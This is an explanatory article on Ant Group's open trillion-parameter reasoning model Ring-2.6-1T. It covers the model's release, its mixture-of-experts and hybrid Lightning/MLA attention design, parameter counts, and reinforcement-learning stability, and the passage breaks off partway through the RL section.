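# Ring-2.6-1T, Ant Group's open trillion-parameter reasoning model

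## What Ant Group released in May 2026

In May 2026, inclusionAI, the open-source AI group of the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, released Ring-2.6-1T under the permissive MIT licence. Ring-2.6-1T is a large language model with about one trillion parameters that writes out its reasoning before it answers. inclusionAI designed it for agent work, such as repairing a fault in a large codebase, where a model has to plan, call other software and act on the results. On some benchmarks, inclusionAI reported higher scores for it than for two proprietary models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

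The release took five weeks and began with hosted access. OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts on to many companies' models, lists 8 May as the release date for both the model (*Ring-2.6-1T*, 2026) and a free version of it (*Ring-2.6-1T (free)*, 2026). For the next six days, the public could prompt the model but not download it. On 14 May, inclusionAI posted the weights, the file that holds the model's parameters, on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and on ModelScope, which is quicker for users in mainland China. Ant Group had released a sister model, Ling-2.6-1T, in much the same way a few weeks earlier. Its weights followed the launch by about a week, according to CnTechPost's *Ant Group open-sources Ling-2.6-1T model* (2026).

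*Ling and Ring 2.6 Technical Report* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) came last, on 13 June. It covers both sister models and has 218 authors. Before then, outsiders had little information about how the company had trained Ring-2.6-1T beyond inclusionAI's *Ring-2.6-1T*, the model card (the descriptive page that accompanies the weights), which left part of the training method for "our upcoming technical report".

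Ring-2.6-1T is an open-weight model, which means that anyone may download, run and alter its parameters. It is less open than ordinary open-source software, because the parameters do not show what text the model was trained on. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *Ling* entry, inclusionAI published the datasets for the later, smaller stage of the previous generation's training but did not disclose those for the main stage.

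### inclusionAI, Ant Group and Alibaba

Ant Group operates Alipay, a Chinese payment and services platform with, by the company's count, more than a billion users. Its AI models circulate under several names. Ant Ling is both the line of models and the team that builds them, which releases its results to what it calls the Inclusion AI community. The weights are published under the name inclusionAI, whose Hugging Face page describes it as the home of Ant Group's open-source projects towards artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that could match people at most intellectual work. Headlines about an "Ant Group", "Ant Ling" or "inclusionAI" model may therefore refer to the same system.

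Some coverage wrongly calls Ant Group a subsidiary of Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company. The German market report *Ant Group veröffentlicht OpenAI-Rivalen*, on an earlier Ling model, describes Ant Group as an Alibaba *Tochter* (subsidiary) and Alibaba as its parent. The mistake is understandable, because Alibaba set up Alipay in 2004 and holds a stake in Ant Group, Alipay's parent. Alibaba gave up its whole interest in Alipay in 2011 so that Alipay could obtain a Chinese payment licence, which at the time had clear rules only for domestically owned firms. It received a 33% stake in Ant Group in 2019 and still held it on 31 March 2026. However, Alibaba (2026) states in its annual report that neither it nor any other shareholder controls Ant Group, so "affiliate", the word the European index uses, fits better. Alibaba also develops its own model family, Qwen, which does not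 include Ling or Ring.

### Parameters, tokens and experts

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training sets, and a model's size is measured by how many it has. Text is measured in tokens, the units that the model reads and writes, each often a word or part of one. In the main stage of training, the software gives the model the beginning of a passage, and the model predicts the next token. The software then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more likely. Over trillions of tokens, these adjustments produce a model that can write.

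The "1T" in Ring-2.6-1T counts parameters, though some press reports mistakenly described it as a model of "1 trillion tokens". A trillion tokens would be very little training text for a model of this size. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 Pro, with 1.02 trillion parameters, was trained on 27 trillion tokens, according to The Standard's *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.5 Pro model under MIT license, topping benchmarks*. Ant Group's own Ling-Plus of March 2025 had 290 billion parameters and was trained on 9 trillion tokens, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】螞蟻推出百靈輕量版、增強版，性能達行業領先水平*. OpenRouter's token figures for Ring-2.6-1T measure context and usage. It lists a context of 262,144 tokens, which is how much text the model can take into account at once, and at one point it counted 472 billion tokens a week passing through the free version.

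Ring-2.6-1T uses a mixture-of-experts design to avoid the time and expense of putting every token through a trillion parameters. Large parts of the model consist of many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The Ling 2.0 series, from which the model descends, has 256 experts and sends each token through "8+1" of them, according to a summary of the series' technical report, *Every Activation Boosted*. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) also lists 256 experts, with eight chosen per token, for two much smaller Ring models with 16 billion and 104 billion parameters.

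Suppose the model is processing "The bank raised its rates" and has reached "bank". Its layers process this token one after another. In a mixture-of-experts layer, a router scores each of the 256 experts and selects the eight with the highest scores. Those eight process the token, along with a shared expert that processes every token. The layer then adds up the results, giving more weight to the experts that scored higher. The other 248 experts are not used for this token. The router may select a different eight for "raised", and the next layer has its own router and experts. Any specialization among the experts develops during training and need not match a human field of expertise.

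The active parameters are the ones used to process a given token, and they largely determine how much computation that token requires. Whoever runs the model must still keep all trillion parameters in memory, because the next token may need any of the experts.

Public sources disagree on how many parameters are active in Ring-2.6-1T. OpenRouter lists 63 billion, while the deployment guide *Ring 2.6 1T*, from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, lists 50 billion. The higher figure is probably right. *Ring-2.5-1T*, from the documentation for a similar program called SGLang, lists 63 billion for the immediate predecessor. Puter, a platform for developers, also repeats inclusionAI's statement that a newer model with about 5.1 billion active parameters has a twelfth as many as the trillion-parameter flagship, which implies about 61 billion for the flagship. The first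 Ling-1T had 50 billion in October 2025, so the vLLM guide may have carried over an old number.

Either way, the share is between 5% and 6.5%, which is higher than the 3.5% of experts used (nine of 257). The difference comes from parts of the model that are not split into experts and process every token, including attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens.

### Thinking models and reinforcement learning

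Developers train a thinking model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The model tries an approach, checks it, and sometimes drops it and starts again. An instant model goes more or less straight to the answer. Ant Group's own figures show the difference on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The instant Ling-1T scored 70.42%, according to the article *All About Ant Group's Ling-1T*. A preview of the thinking model Ring-1T, from the same Ling 2.0 generation, scored 92.6, according to TechNode's *Ant Group open sources Ring-1T-Preview* (2025).

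The reasoning uses tokens, which adds time and expense. When Ant Group (2026) announced a later instant model, Ling-2.5-1T, it said the model used about 5,890 tokens on the 2026 AIME, while leading thinking models with comparable results typically needed 15,000 to 23,000. Token use matters more in agent work than on a single competition problem, because one job may require dozens of calls to the model. For this reason, Ring-2.6-1T has two levels of reasoning effort, high and xhigh. High is the lower level, and inclusionAI recommends it for everyday use.

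Developers commonly teach a model to reason in this way by reinforcement learning (RL). The main stage of training needs only text to imitate, whereas in RL the model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts it towards the attempts that earn a reward. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, the model might write eight complete attempts, called rollouts. A checking program rewards those with the correct final answer. The training software then changes the parameters so that the tokens in the rewarded attempts become more likely and those in the failures less likely. Developers need a way to check whether a solution works, but they don't have to supply a worked solution. They can use the same procedure for agent tasks, where the reward may depend on whether the repaired code passes its tests, but a single rollout can then involve many steps and take far longer.

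### The Ling and Ring family

Each model's name gives its kind, generation and size, in that order. Up to version 2.6, Ling models answer immediately, while Ring models reason before answering. A third series, Ming, handles images and sound as well as text. Ant Group released the trillion-parameter Ling and Ring models within eight months.

| Model | Kind | Release | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
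| Ling-1T | instant | October 2025 | First Ling model with a trillion parameters |
| Ring-1T | thinking | October 2025 | Long reasoning added to the same generation |
| Ling-2.5-1T | instant | February 2026 | Longer context, up to 1 million tokens, and shorter answers |
| Ring-2.5-1T | thinking | February 2026 | Cheaper attention, for faster output on long texts |
| Ling-2.6-1T | instant | April 2026 | Less wordy reasoning; more reliable work in several steps |
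| Ring-2.6-1T | thinking | May 2026 | Two levels of reasoning effort; RL aimed at long agent tasks |

Ant Group released a preview of Ring-1T at the end of September 2025, while the full version was still in training, and later released the finished model alongside Ling-1T. Ring-2.5-1T became available on 13 February 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *Ant Group open sources trillion-level thinking model Ring-2.5-1T* (2026). The article also reports the company's claim that, with the new attention mechanism, the model generates output more than three times as fast as the previous generation once a text exceeds 32,000 tokens. The weights for Ling-2.6-1T date from 30 April. Its model card, inclusionAI's *Ling-2.6-1T*, emphasizes efficiency and describes a training reward that discourages redundant reasoning.

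Ant Group presented the two 2.5 models as an evolution of the Ling 2.0 series, and Li and colleagues write that they made the 2.6 models by upgrading the Ling 2.0 base instead of training from scratch. Ring-2.6-1T therefore builds on work that the company had done by October 2025.

Ring-2.6-1T seems to be the last model in the Ring line. It is the only model in inclusionAI's *Ring 2.6* collection, and by late August 2026 inclusionAI's page had a collection for Ling 3.0 but none for a Ring 3.0. The two lines have probably merged, since Ling 3.0 Flash can answer with or without a thinking phase, which leaves less need for a separate Ring version. The newer releases are also smaller. Ling 3.1 Flash, released in mid-October, has 560 billion parameters, according to ChinaTalk's *Why a Chinese AI Lab's Product Lead Thinks AGI is "Inevitable"*, and Ling-3.2-air, released on 24 November, has 124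 billion, according to IT之家's *蚂蚁 Ling-3.2-air 模型发布并开源*.

### The claim about GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro

The headline claim that Ring-2.6-1T "beats GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro" applies to one test rather than to overall performance. In the text of the model card, inclusionAI reports beating both models only on PinchBench, a test of practical agent tasks, where Ring-2.6-1T scored 87.60 at the high setting. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples, Ring-2.6-1T at the xhigh setting scored higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The text does not mention GPT-5.4 for that test.

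inclusionAI makes more modest claims about other benchmarks. It places the model "among the top" on ClawEval, another agent test, and level with several leading models on the 2026 AIME. On the telecom part of Tau2-Bench, which simulates customer service, it reports that the model scored less than one point below the highest-scoring model. OpenRouter's listing nonetheless includes TAU2-Bench among the benchmarks on which Ring-2.6-1T delivers "leading results".

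## Rebuilding an existing model with cheaper attention

To build Ring-2.6-1T, Ant Group's engineers took the base of Ling-1T, replaced the attention in all 80 layers with two forms that use less memory and time, and trained the altered model on roughly another 9.6 trillion tokens. An agent repairing code may accumulate 100,000 tokens of files, error messages and its own reasoning, and ordinary attention uses a great deal of memory and time at such lengths. inclusionAI's card *Ling-2.6-1T-base* describes the resulting base model, from which inclusionAI made both Ling-2.6-1T and Ring-2.6-1T.

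### Why ordinary attention is costly on long texts

Attention lets the model connect "its" with "bank" in "The bank raised its rates". Each layer of Ring-2.6-1T represents every token as a list of 8,192 numbers and multiplies that list by trained matrices to produce shorter lists called queries, keys and values. A key acts as a label, a value holds the content under that label, and a query describes the content to look up for the current token.

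For the token at position $t$, the layer compares the query $q_t$ with the key $k_s$ of every token up to that point. Each comparison multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, which gives a score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. It exaggerates differences, so a key that matches well can take nearly all the weight. The output is the weighted sum of the values:

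$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} \frac{e^{\,q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{r \le t} e^{\,q_t \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d}}}\; v_s$$

Here $d = 128$ is the number of entries in each query or key. The layer does this in 64 parallel "heads", each with its own query.

When the model reads a prompt, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the prompt's length. A prompt of 4,096 tokens needs about 8.4 million comparisons per head in each layer. A prompt of 131,072 tokens is 32 times as long and needs about 8.6 billion, or 1,024 times as many.

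Reading from memory also slows down writing. The model produces one token at a time, and each new token needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones. The software stores these in the KV cache to avoid computing them again, but the graphics processor (GPU) still has to read the whole cache for every token it writes. According to *Every Attention Matters*, Ant Group's 2025 paper on two smaller Ring models, the amount of cache the GPU has to read is a key factor in how fast a model writes, because memory bandwidth is limited.

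Ling-1T already used grouped-query attention (GQA), in which several query heads share one key and one value, to shrink its cache. It has 64 query heads and 8 key-value heads of size 128, so each layer stores 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 numbers per token. Over 80 layers, at two bytes a number, that is 327,680 bytes per token. A single conversation of 131,072 tokens, the context length inclusionAI gives for Ring-2.6-1T before any extension, therefore needs a 43 GB cache, and a server usually handles dozens of conversations at once.

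### Lightning Attention

Lightning Attention removes the softmax. The score $q_t k_s^{\top}$ then multiplies the value directly, and a factor $\lambda$ slightly below one makes older tokens count for less:

$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} \lambda^{t-s}\,(q_t k_s^{\top})\,v_s \;=\; q_t \sum_{s \le t} \lambda^{t-s}\, k_s^{\top} v_s$$

The two sides are equal because matrix multiplication gives the same result however the factors are grouped. On the right-hand side, the sum no longer contains the query. The software can therefore keep the sum as a running total and bring in each query at the end. With vectors written as rows, the recurrence in *Every Attention Matters* is:

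$$KV_0 = 0, \qquad KV_t = \lambda\, KV_{t-1} + k_t^{\top} v_t, \qquad o_t = q_t\, KV_t$$

For each head, the state $KV_t$ is a 128 × 128 table of numbers, and its size stays the same however many tokens the model has read. For each new token, the software scales the numbers down slightly, adds the product of the new key and value, and multiplies the updated table by the query.

In a small example, keys and values have two numbers each and λ is 0.9. The first token has the key (1, 0) and the value (5, 2), so the table's top row becomes (5, 2). The second token has the key (0, 1) and the value (3, 7), which goes into the bottom row while the top row fades to (4.5, 1.8). A query of (1, 0) now returns (4.5, 1.8), the first token's value slightly faded. If a third token has the key (1, 0) again and the value (1, 1), the top row becomes (5.05, 2.62). This blends the first and third values, and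 no later query can separate them, whereas an ordinary cache would still hold both.

In Ant Group's experiments, spacing the heads' decay rates by a power law instead of evenly lowered the training loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, by about 0.04. Adding position markers to the same layers lowered it by only 0.004. In *bailing_moe_linear*, vLLM's source code for running this architecture, each head has its own decay rate, which does not depend on the content of the text. The rates fall steadily from the first layer to the last, so early layers mainly use nearby text, while in late layers the influence of earlier text fades very slowly.

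Computing the recurrence directly would mean processing a prompt one token at a time, which wastes a GPU's ability to do many calculations at once. Lightning Attention instead splits the text into blocks, of 256 tokens in vLLM's code. It compares tokens directly within each block and uses the running table for everything before that block. *Various Lengths, Constant Speed* (2024) tested the method and found that processing time grew in proportion to the text's length. With FlashAttention-2, then the fastest implementation of softmax attention, it grew with the square of the length.

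### Multi-head latent attention

The other replacement, multi-head latent attention (MLA), keeps the softmax and one cache entry for every token, but makes each entry smaller. An MLA layer multiplies the token's 8,192 numbers, $h_t$, by a matrix that reduces them to 512, and caches that short list, $c_t$. Further matrices can expand it into a key and value for each head $i$:

$$c_t = h_t W^{\text{down}}, \qquad k_t^{(i)} = c_t W_K^{(i)}, \qquad v_t^{(i)} = c_t W_V^{(i)}$$

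Storing separate keys and values for 64 heads would take 16,384 numbers. Storing only 512 works because the heads' keys and values contain much of the same information.

The software can skip the expansion. The score of a query $q$ against the key expanded from a short list $c$ is $q\,(c\,W_K)^{\top}$, which equals $(q\,W_K^{\top})\,c^{\top}$. The software can therefore multiply the query by $W_K^{\top}$ once and compare the result directly with the short lists.

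This shortcut fails with RoPE, the method that Ling-1T and most other current models use to mark a token's position. RoPE rotates pairs of numbers in the token's query and key through an angle that grows with position. The angle differs for every token, so no single matrix can account for it. MLA therefore stores position in a separate key that all heads share. vLLM's code defaults to 512 numbers for the compressed vector and 64 for this key, which makes 576 per token in each MLA layer, compared with 2,048 in each Ling-1T layer. The model card for the smaller *Ling-2.6-flash-base* also gives 512 for the compressed vector.

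The model card for Ring-2.5-1T mistakenly expands MLA as "Multi-head Linear Attention". MLA is not linear, because it compares each token with every earlier one. Its cache grows with the text, and because it keeps the softmax, it can pick out a single token among a hundred thousand.

### Seven Lightning layers to one MLA layer

Ant Group arranged the 80 layers in ten groups of eight, each with seven Lightning layers followed by one MLA layer. This gives the model 70 Lightning layers and 10 MLA layers. The Lightning layers keep compute and memory use down, and the MLA layers provide the exact lookup that the Lightning layers' fixed-size tables cannot.

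The ratio comes from experiments on smaller models in *Every Attention Matters*. The team trained models with different numbers of linear layers per group and different amounts of computation, then fitted a curve relating computation to loss for each design. Such scaling curves let developers compare designs at amounts of computation too large to test repeatedly. Designs that mixed linear and softmax layers reached a lower loss than pure softmax attention throughout, and groups with seven linear layers did well at the larger amounts of computation. The team used seven linear layers for each softmax layer in its 104-billion-parameter model and four in its 16-billion-parameter model.

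These experiments only partly support the layout of Ring-2.6-1T. Their softmax layers used GQA, where Ring-2.6-1T uses MLA, and Ring-2.6-1T is about ten times the size of the larger released model. They also measured loss averaged over all tokens, which would barely rise if a model predicted ordinary prose very well but failed to copy a serial number from 90,000 tokens earlier.

Other developers have chosen lower ratios of linear to MLA layers. *FG$^2$-GDN* (2026) uses three linear layers to one MLA layer in its experiments, following Kimi Linear, a design from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model released in July 2026, has 69 linear and 24 MLA layers, according to a reference in *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), which is also close to three to one. The table shows how much memory the higher ratio saves in one conversation of 131,072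 tokens, assuming two bytes per cached number and two to four bytes per number in the Lightning state.

| Layers | Memory for 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|
| 80 GQA (Ling-1T) | 43 GB |
| 70 Lightning, 10 GQA | 5.5 to 5.7 GB |
| 60 Lightning, 20 MLA (three to one) | 3.1 to 3.3 GB |
| 70 Lightning, 10 MLA (Ring-2.6-1T) | 1.7 to 1.8 GB |

In the last row, the MLA cache takes 10 × 576 × 2 bytes per token, or 1.5 GB in all. The Lightning state has 70 × 64 × 128 × 128 numbers, about 73 million, which take up 0.15 to 0.3 GB regardless of the text's length. Ring-2.6-1T therefore needs about a twenty-fifth of the memory that Ling-1T's attention would. Most of the saving comes from introducing Lightning layers. Raising the ratio of Lightning to MLA layers from three to one to seven to one halves the remaining memory, which is a much smaller saving but still worthwhile for a company that serves many users.

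One layer's Lightning state holds as many numbers as the old cache did for 512 tokens, so it uses more memory than the cache on shorter texts.

The model keeps MLA in every eighth layer. This regular spacing is simple to build and run, but a different set of ten layers might have worked better. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (Lan, Zheng et al., 2026) argues that the quality of a converted model depends critically on which layers keep full attention, and that fixed patterns are a rule of thumb that ignores how layers depend on one another.

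### Counting the active parameters

The new attention uses less memory but more parameters, which explains the conflicting counts of 50 and 63 billion active parameters. The base model's card gives about 63 billion and lists enough dimensions to calculate the correct count.

Each expert consists of three matrices of 8,192 × 2,048 numbers, for a total of 50.3 million parameters. Each token passes through nine experts in each of 76 layers. Instead of experts, the first four layers each have one larger network of 453 million parameters, which every token uses. The model also has two tables with an entry for each of the 157,184 tokens in its vocabulary. One converts tokens into numbers, and the other converts numbers back into tokens. Ant Group counts both tables as active parameters. *Every Attention Matters* lists Ant Group's 104-billion-parameter model at 7.4 billion active parameters with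 these tables and 6.1 billion without them, and the difference matches the size of the two tables.

In Ling-1T, each attention layer had 8,192 × 8,192 matrices for the queries and the output. The key and value matrices were an eighth of that width because eight query heads shared each key. Together, these matrices had 151 million parameters per layer. In vLLM's code, the query heads in a Lightning layer don't share keys, so the key and value matrices are also full-width. The layer has a fifth full-width matrix for a gate, which scales each part of the result up or down, bringing the total to 336 million parameters. The ten MLA layers have about 112 million each if they compress their queries as the model's smaller sibling does.

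| Active parameters, in billions | Ling-1T | Ring-2.6-1T |
|---|---|---|
| Nine experts in each of 76 layers | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Four layers without experts | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Vocabulary tables | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Attention | 12.1 | 24.6 |
| Total | 50.9 | 63.4 |

The totals agree with the model card for Ring-2.5-1T, where inclusionAI writes that the change of architecture raised the active parameters from 51 to 63 billion. The figure of eight key-value heads in Ling-1T is inferred, but it fits the 51 billion better than four heads, which would give about 50.2 billion, or sixteen, which would give about 52.2 billion. Counting all 257 experts in each layer instead of nine gives a total of about 1,012 billion parameters, close to the 1,012.5 billion in a DEV.co listing based on Ring-2.5-1T's Hugging Face page.

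So 63 billion is right for Ring-2.6-1T, and the 50 billion in vLLM's deployment guide matches the figure on the original *Ling-1T* card.

### Converting the model

Li and colleagues call the first stage of the rebuilding "architectural migration pre-training". The base model's card divides the work into a conversion to Lightning Attention, a "linear warmup", a conversion to MLA, an "MLA warmup", and full continued pre-training. A warmup is training in which the altered model recovers what the change damaged.

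The engineers began by converting 70 of the 80 GQA layers into Lightning layers. Much of a GQA layer can carry over, since both kinds of layer have matrices for queries, keys, values and output. Each old key-value head served eight query heads, so the obvious starting point is to copy it eight times. However, the same matrices give different results without the softmax, and the gate has no counterpart in the old model. *Taylor-Calibrate* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty with a related kind of linear attention, where copying the old attention matrices leaves the new decay and gates undetermined and the conversion is "still brittle". Lightning's decay is fixed in advance, but the warm-up still had to train the gate and adapt the copied matrices.

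Doing this step first had the advantage that the other ten layers kept their ordinary attention, which worked as before, while the model adjusted to its 70 new layers. Ant Group may or may not have chosen the order for this reason.

Those ten layers then had to become MLA layers, and a feature of Ling-1T stood in the way. NVIDIA's *Ling 2.0*, a guide to the model family, lists query-key normalisation, which keeps scores from growing out of control during training. For each head, the layer divides a key by its own typical size and multiplies it by a trained list of numbers, $\gamma$:

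$$\hat{k}_t = \gamma \odot \frac{k_t}{\mathrm{rms}(k_t)}$$

Here $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and rms is the root mean square of the key's entries. The list $\gamma$ is the same for every token, so the engineers could multiply it into the key matrix. The divisor is different for each token, so no fixed matrix can reproduce it. MLA needs keys that a fixed matrix can rebuild from the compressed list, so this part of the conversion could only be approximate. inclusionAI writes in the Ring-2.5-1T card that it converted the layers "approximately", with "targeted adaptations" for the normalisation and for RoPE. As a result, MLA layers in vLLM's code normalise only the compressed lists, while Lightning layers can still normalise each head's queries and keys.

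For the conversion itself, Ant Group used TransMLA, a method published by Meng and colleagues in 2025. *TransMLA* starts from the observation that many companies have invested heavily in GQA models and have little reason to train MLA models from scratch. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. Rewrite the GQA layer in the form of an MLA layer. Apart from the position markers, the rewritten layer computes exactly what the old one did, so nothing is lost yet.
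2. Change the coordinates of the keys so that most of the information about position moves into the first few heads.
3. Keep the position markers in the first head only, and drop them from the others. This is where the approximation begins.

The last step is to compress the rest of the keys together with the values. *GQLA* (2026), which adapts the method, explains that the software first brings the keys and values to a similar scale so that whichever has the larger numbers doesn't dominate the compression. The software then runs sample text through the model, uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which the keys and values vary most, and keeps only those. In Ring-2.6-1T, 2,048 numbers per token had to fit into 576.

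Ling-1T rotates only half of each head's 128 numbers, which made the conversion easier because the other half carried no position markers that needed separating. A later paper, *MLAfication* (2026), reports converting trained models to MLA with controlled loss of quality, including models with query-key normalisation and mixtures of experts.

### Continued training and the 9.6 trillion tokens

After the second warm-up, Ant Group resumed ordinary next-token training with the complete new architecture. The text included records of tool use and coding, long documents, web pages chosen for factual and scientific content, mathematics, code, and material in 21 languages. Next came mid-training, a late stage with longer texts. Over the whole process, the company lengthened the training passages from 4,000 tokens to 32,000 and then to 256,000.

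Starting with short passages makes sense for this architecture because, according to *Every Attention Matters*, linear attention has a clear advantage only above about 8,000 tokens. Below that length, the experts in a mixture-of-experts model take up most of the computation.

The migration reportedly used 0.4 trillion tokens, continued pre-training 8 trillion and mid-training 1.2 trillion, which add up to the 9.6 trillion on the model card. Most of this training probably took place before February 2026. SGLang's *Ling-2.5-1T* says the training text had grown from 20 to 29 trillion tokens by that model's release, and the 2.5 models already had the seven-to-one layout. Ring-2.6-1T therefore seems to have inherited its new attention and most of the additional training from the 2.5 generation.

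Conversion alone can take far less training data. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* describes converting models from Alibaba's Qwen3 series into mixtures of linear and softmax attention with 2.3 billion tokens, and reports performance comparable to the originals. Ant Group's migration stage used about 170 times as many tokens. The model then trained on another 9.2 trillion tokens, mostly to learn new things, which makes it hard to interpret the comparison between the old and new base models.

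| Benchmark | What it tests | Ling-2.0-1T-base | Ling-2.6-1T-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | short factual questions | 20.87 | 38.26 |
| LongBench v2 | questions about long documents | 30.02 | 43.54 |
| L-Eval | understanding of long documents | 72.30 | 76.21 |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 41.92 | 45.45 |
| LiveCodeBench | programming problems | 40.09 | 44.27 |
| MMLU-Pro | broad academic knowledge | 67.91 | 67.79 |

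The new base model outperforms the old one on fourteen of the fifteen benchmarks that inclusionAI lists on the card, all except MMLU-Pro. This is good evidence that the rebuilt model is at least as capable as the old one, but it does not isolate the effect of changing the attention. The largest gain is on SimpleQA, which reflects how many facts a model has learned, and the obvious explanation is that Ant Group added text rich in facts.

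Even the large gain on long documents may have little to do with the new attention. The smaller Ling-2.6-flash-base was converted in the same way, with the same ratio and number of tokens, and its LongBench v2 score rose only from 33.40 to 34.19. Its score on the programming test HumanEval-Plus fell from 83.54 to 81.10. A benefit from the architecture should have appeared in both models. A fairer test would continue training the old GQA model on the same 9.6 trillion tokens, but the expense makes that unlikely at this scale.

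### What the new attention gained

The clearest gain is speed. For Ring-2.5-1T, which has the same attention, inclusionAI reports a threefold speed-up beyond 32,000 tokens and a more than tenfold drop in memory access. The drop in memory access is consistent with the model's dimensions. At 32,768 tokens, the old cache takes up 10.7 GB per conversation, while the new cache and state together take up 0.5 to 0.7 GB, a twentieth to a sixteenth as much.

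The threefold gain in speed depends on how many requests the model handles at once. inclusionAI's published speed comparisons ran 64 simultaneous requests on a machine with eight GPUs. At 32,768 tokens per request, the old design's caches would need almost 700 GB and the new design's about 40 GB, which leaves far more room for other conversations. A single user would benefit less. If each parameter takes one byte, the GPUs have to read about 12.5 GB more attention parameters for every token written than they did with Ling-1T. By a rough count of memory reads alone, the smaller cache makes up for this only beyond about 40,000 tokens. At 131,072 tokens, the GPUs would read about 65 GB per token for one user's request instead of 94 GB, or about 30% less.

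inclusionAI also compared the architecture with that of Kimi K2, a Moonshot model with only 32 billion active parameters. It reports that its own design was faster on long tasks despite having twice as many, and that the lead grew with the length of the output. Measurements on small models point the same way. According to Ant Group's post *Ring-flash-linear-2.0*, a Ring model with 16 billion parameters took 40% less time to finish answers of about 16,000 tokens than its counterpart with standard attention.

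Faster writing also helps reinforcement learning, where generating the rollouts is often the bottleneck.

### What linear attention can lose

A Lightning layer may fail to recover one exact detail from far back in the context, such as a file path or a variable name. In the small example above, two tokens with the same key were blended together, and no query could separate them. Real keys have 128 numbers, so a head's table can keep at most 128 entries fully separate. With 131,072 tokens in the context, many keys must overlap, and the decay also fades older entries.

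Ant Group found this weakness in practice. *Every Attention Matters* reports that linear attention performs about as well as softmax attention on most tasks but worse at retrieval, which means finding specific information in the text. Citing earlier work, it adds that models combining the two match and even surpass pure softmax models at retrieval. This is plausible, because a few softmax layers can fetch the exact token and pass it on to the other layers. But the scores on the base model's card do not show whether ten softmax layers out of 80 are enough. LongBench v2 and L-Eval mostly test whether a model understands a long document, and a model can often answer such questions from the gist. A direct test would be to hide many similar strings in a long text, ask the model for one of them, and compare the result with that of a pure softmax model given the same training.

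The ten MLA layers also lose some information, since they store 576 numbers for each token where Ling-1T stored 2,048. But they keep a separate entry for every token, so similar tokens may become harder to tell apart, though they don't merge into one entry.

Ant Group has since changed the linear part of the design. vLLM's code for the next generation, *bailing_moe_v3*, replaces Lightning Attention with an update rule called KDA, evidently the Kimi Delta Attention that Moonshot uses in Kimi K3. vLLM's guide *Ling-3.0-flash* shows that MLA remains in a model that runs on this code. For each token, KDA calculates how much of the state to forget and how strongly to write. Before writing, it subtracts what the table already holds under that key. In the small example, the third token's value could then replace the first one's instead of blending with it.

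## Keeping reinforcement learning stable at a trillion parameters

Ant Group used reinforcement learning to train the rebuilt model to reason and to work as an agent. In a large mixture-of-experts model, this training can collapse even when the tasks and rewards are sound. One program generates the rollouts and another computes the updates, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. This training-inference mismatch can grow until the updates make the model worse. Ant Group's researchers have published two methods for containing it, IcePop in September 2025 and KPop in May 2026.

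### Two programs with the same parameters

vLLM and SGLang write text quickly, but developers compute the updates with other software, such as NVIDIA's Megatron. Both programs load the same parameters. Once a rollout is complete, the training software reads it through and calculates the probability that it would have given each token.

The two probabilities should be equal, but they differ because computers round numbers, which makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions. In bfloat16, a number format common in AI training, the numbers just above 256 are 2 apart. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, while adding the two ones first and then adding the result to 256 gives 258. Each program orders its sums to suit its task, so small differences arise in every layer. The Lightning layers in Ring-2.6-1T probably add to these differences, because training software processes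 text in blocks, whereas generation software updates the running table one token at a time.

These differences mostly stay small in a model without experts, but a router can magnify them. If the experts in eighth and ninth place have almost the same score, a rounding difference can swap them, and the token then passes through different parameters in the two programs. This changes the input to every later layer, which may change other close routing choices.

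*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, a small Alibaba model with routers in 24 layers, each picking four experts per token. At 6,000 positions in the model's own answers, the two programs picked different experts in 3.69 layers on average, and they agreed in all 24 layers at only 8% of the positions. The probabilities they gave to the most likely next tokens differed by a factor of more than 1.65 in 9.87% of cases, compared with 0.003% in a related model without experts.

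Routing differences at the current token are only part of the cause. Even when both programs picked the same experts in every layer, 4.51% of the probabilities differed by that much. Yu and colleagues suggest that different expert choices at earlier tokens may already have changed the context. Ring-2.6-1T has 76 layers with experts, which gives each token more chances of a near-tie between experts.

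### How the mismatch grows

Reinforcement learning uses a sample of rollouts to estimate which tokens lead to success. The calculation assumes that the model being trained generated the sample. When there is a mismatch, the sample in effect comes from a slightly different model, so the update is slightly wrong.

Long answers make this worse, because an early difference alters the calculations for later tokens. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), who introduced IcePop, found that the differences varied more widely at later positions even before the first update. After some training, the differences had grown at early positions too.

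Small differences also multiply over a whole answer. Suppose the training software assigns each token a probability that is, on average, 0.05% lower than the one the generation software assigned. Over 10,000 tokens, the probability of the complete answer becomes about 150 times lower (0.9995^10,000 ≈ 0.0067). Ant Group allowed rollouts of up to 65,536 tokens when it trained Ring-1T.

The mismatch can also feed on itself from one update to the next. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Every Step Evolves*, the technical report on Ring-1T, give a theorem about this growth. They measure the mismatch after update $n$ by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $\delta_n$, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and rises as they move apart:

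$$\delta_{n+1} \ge \left(1 + \frac{\eta}{2}\,\mu\right)\delta_n$$

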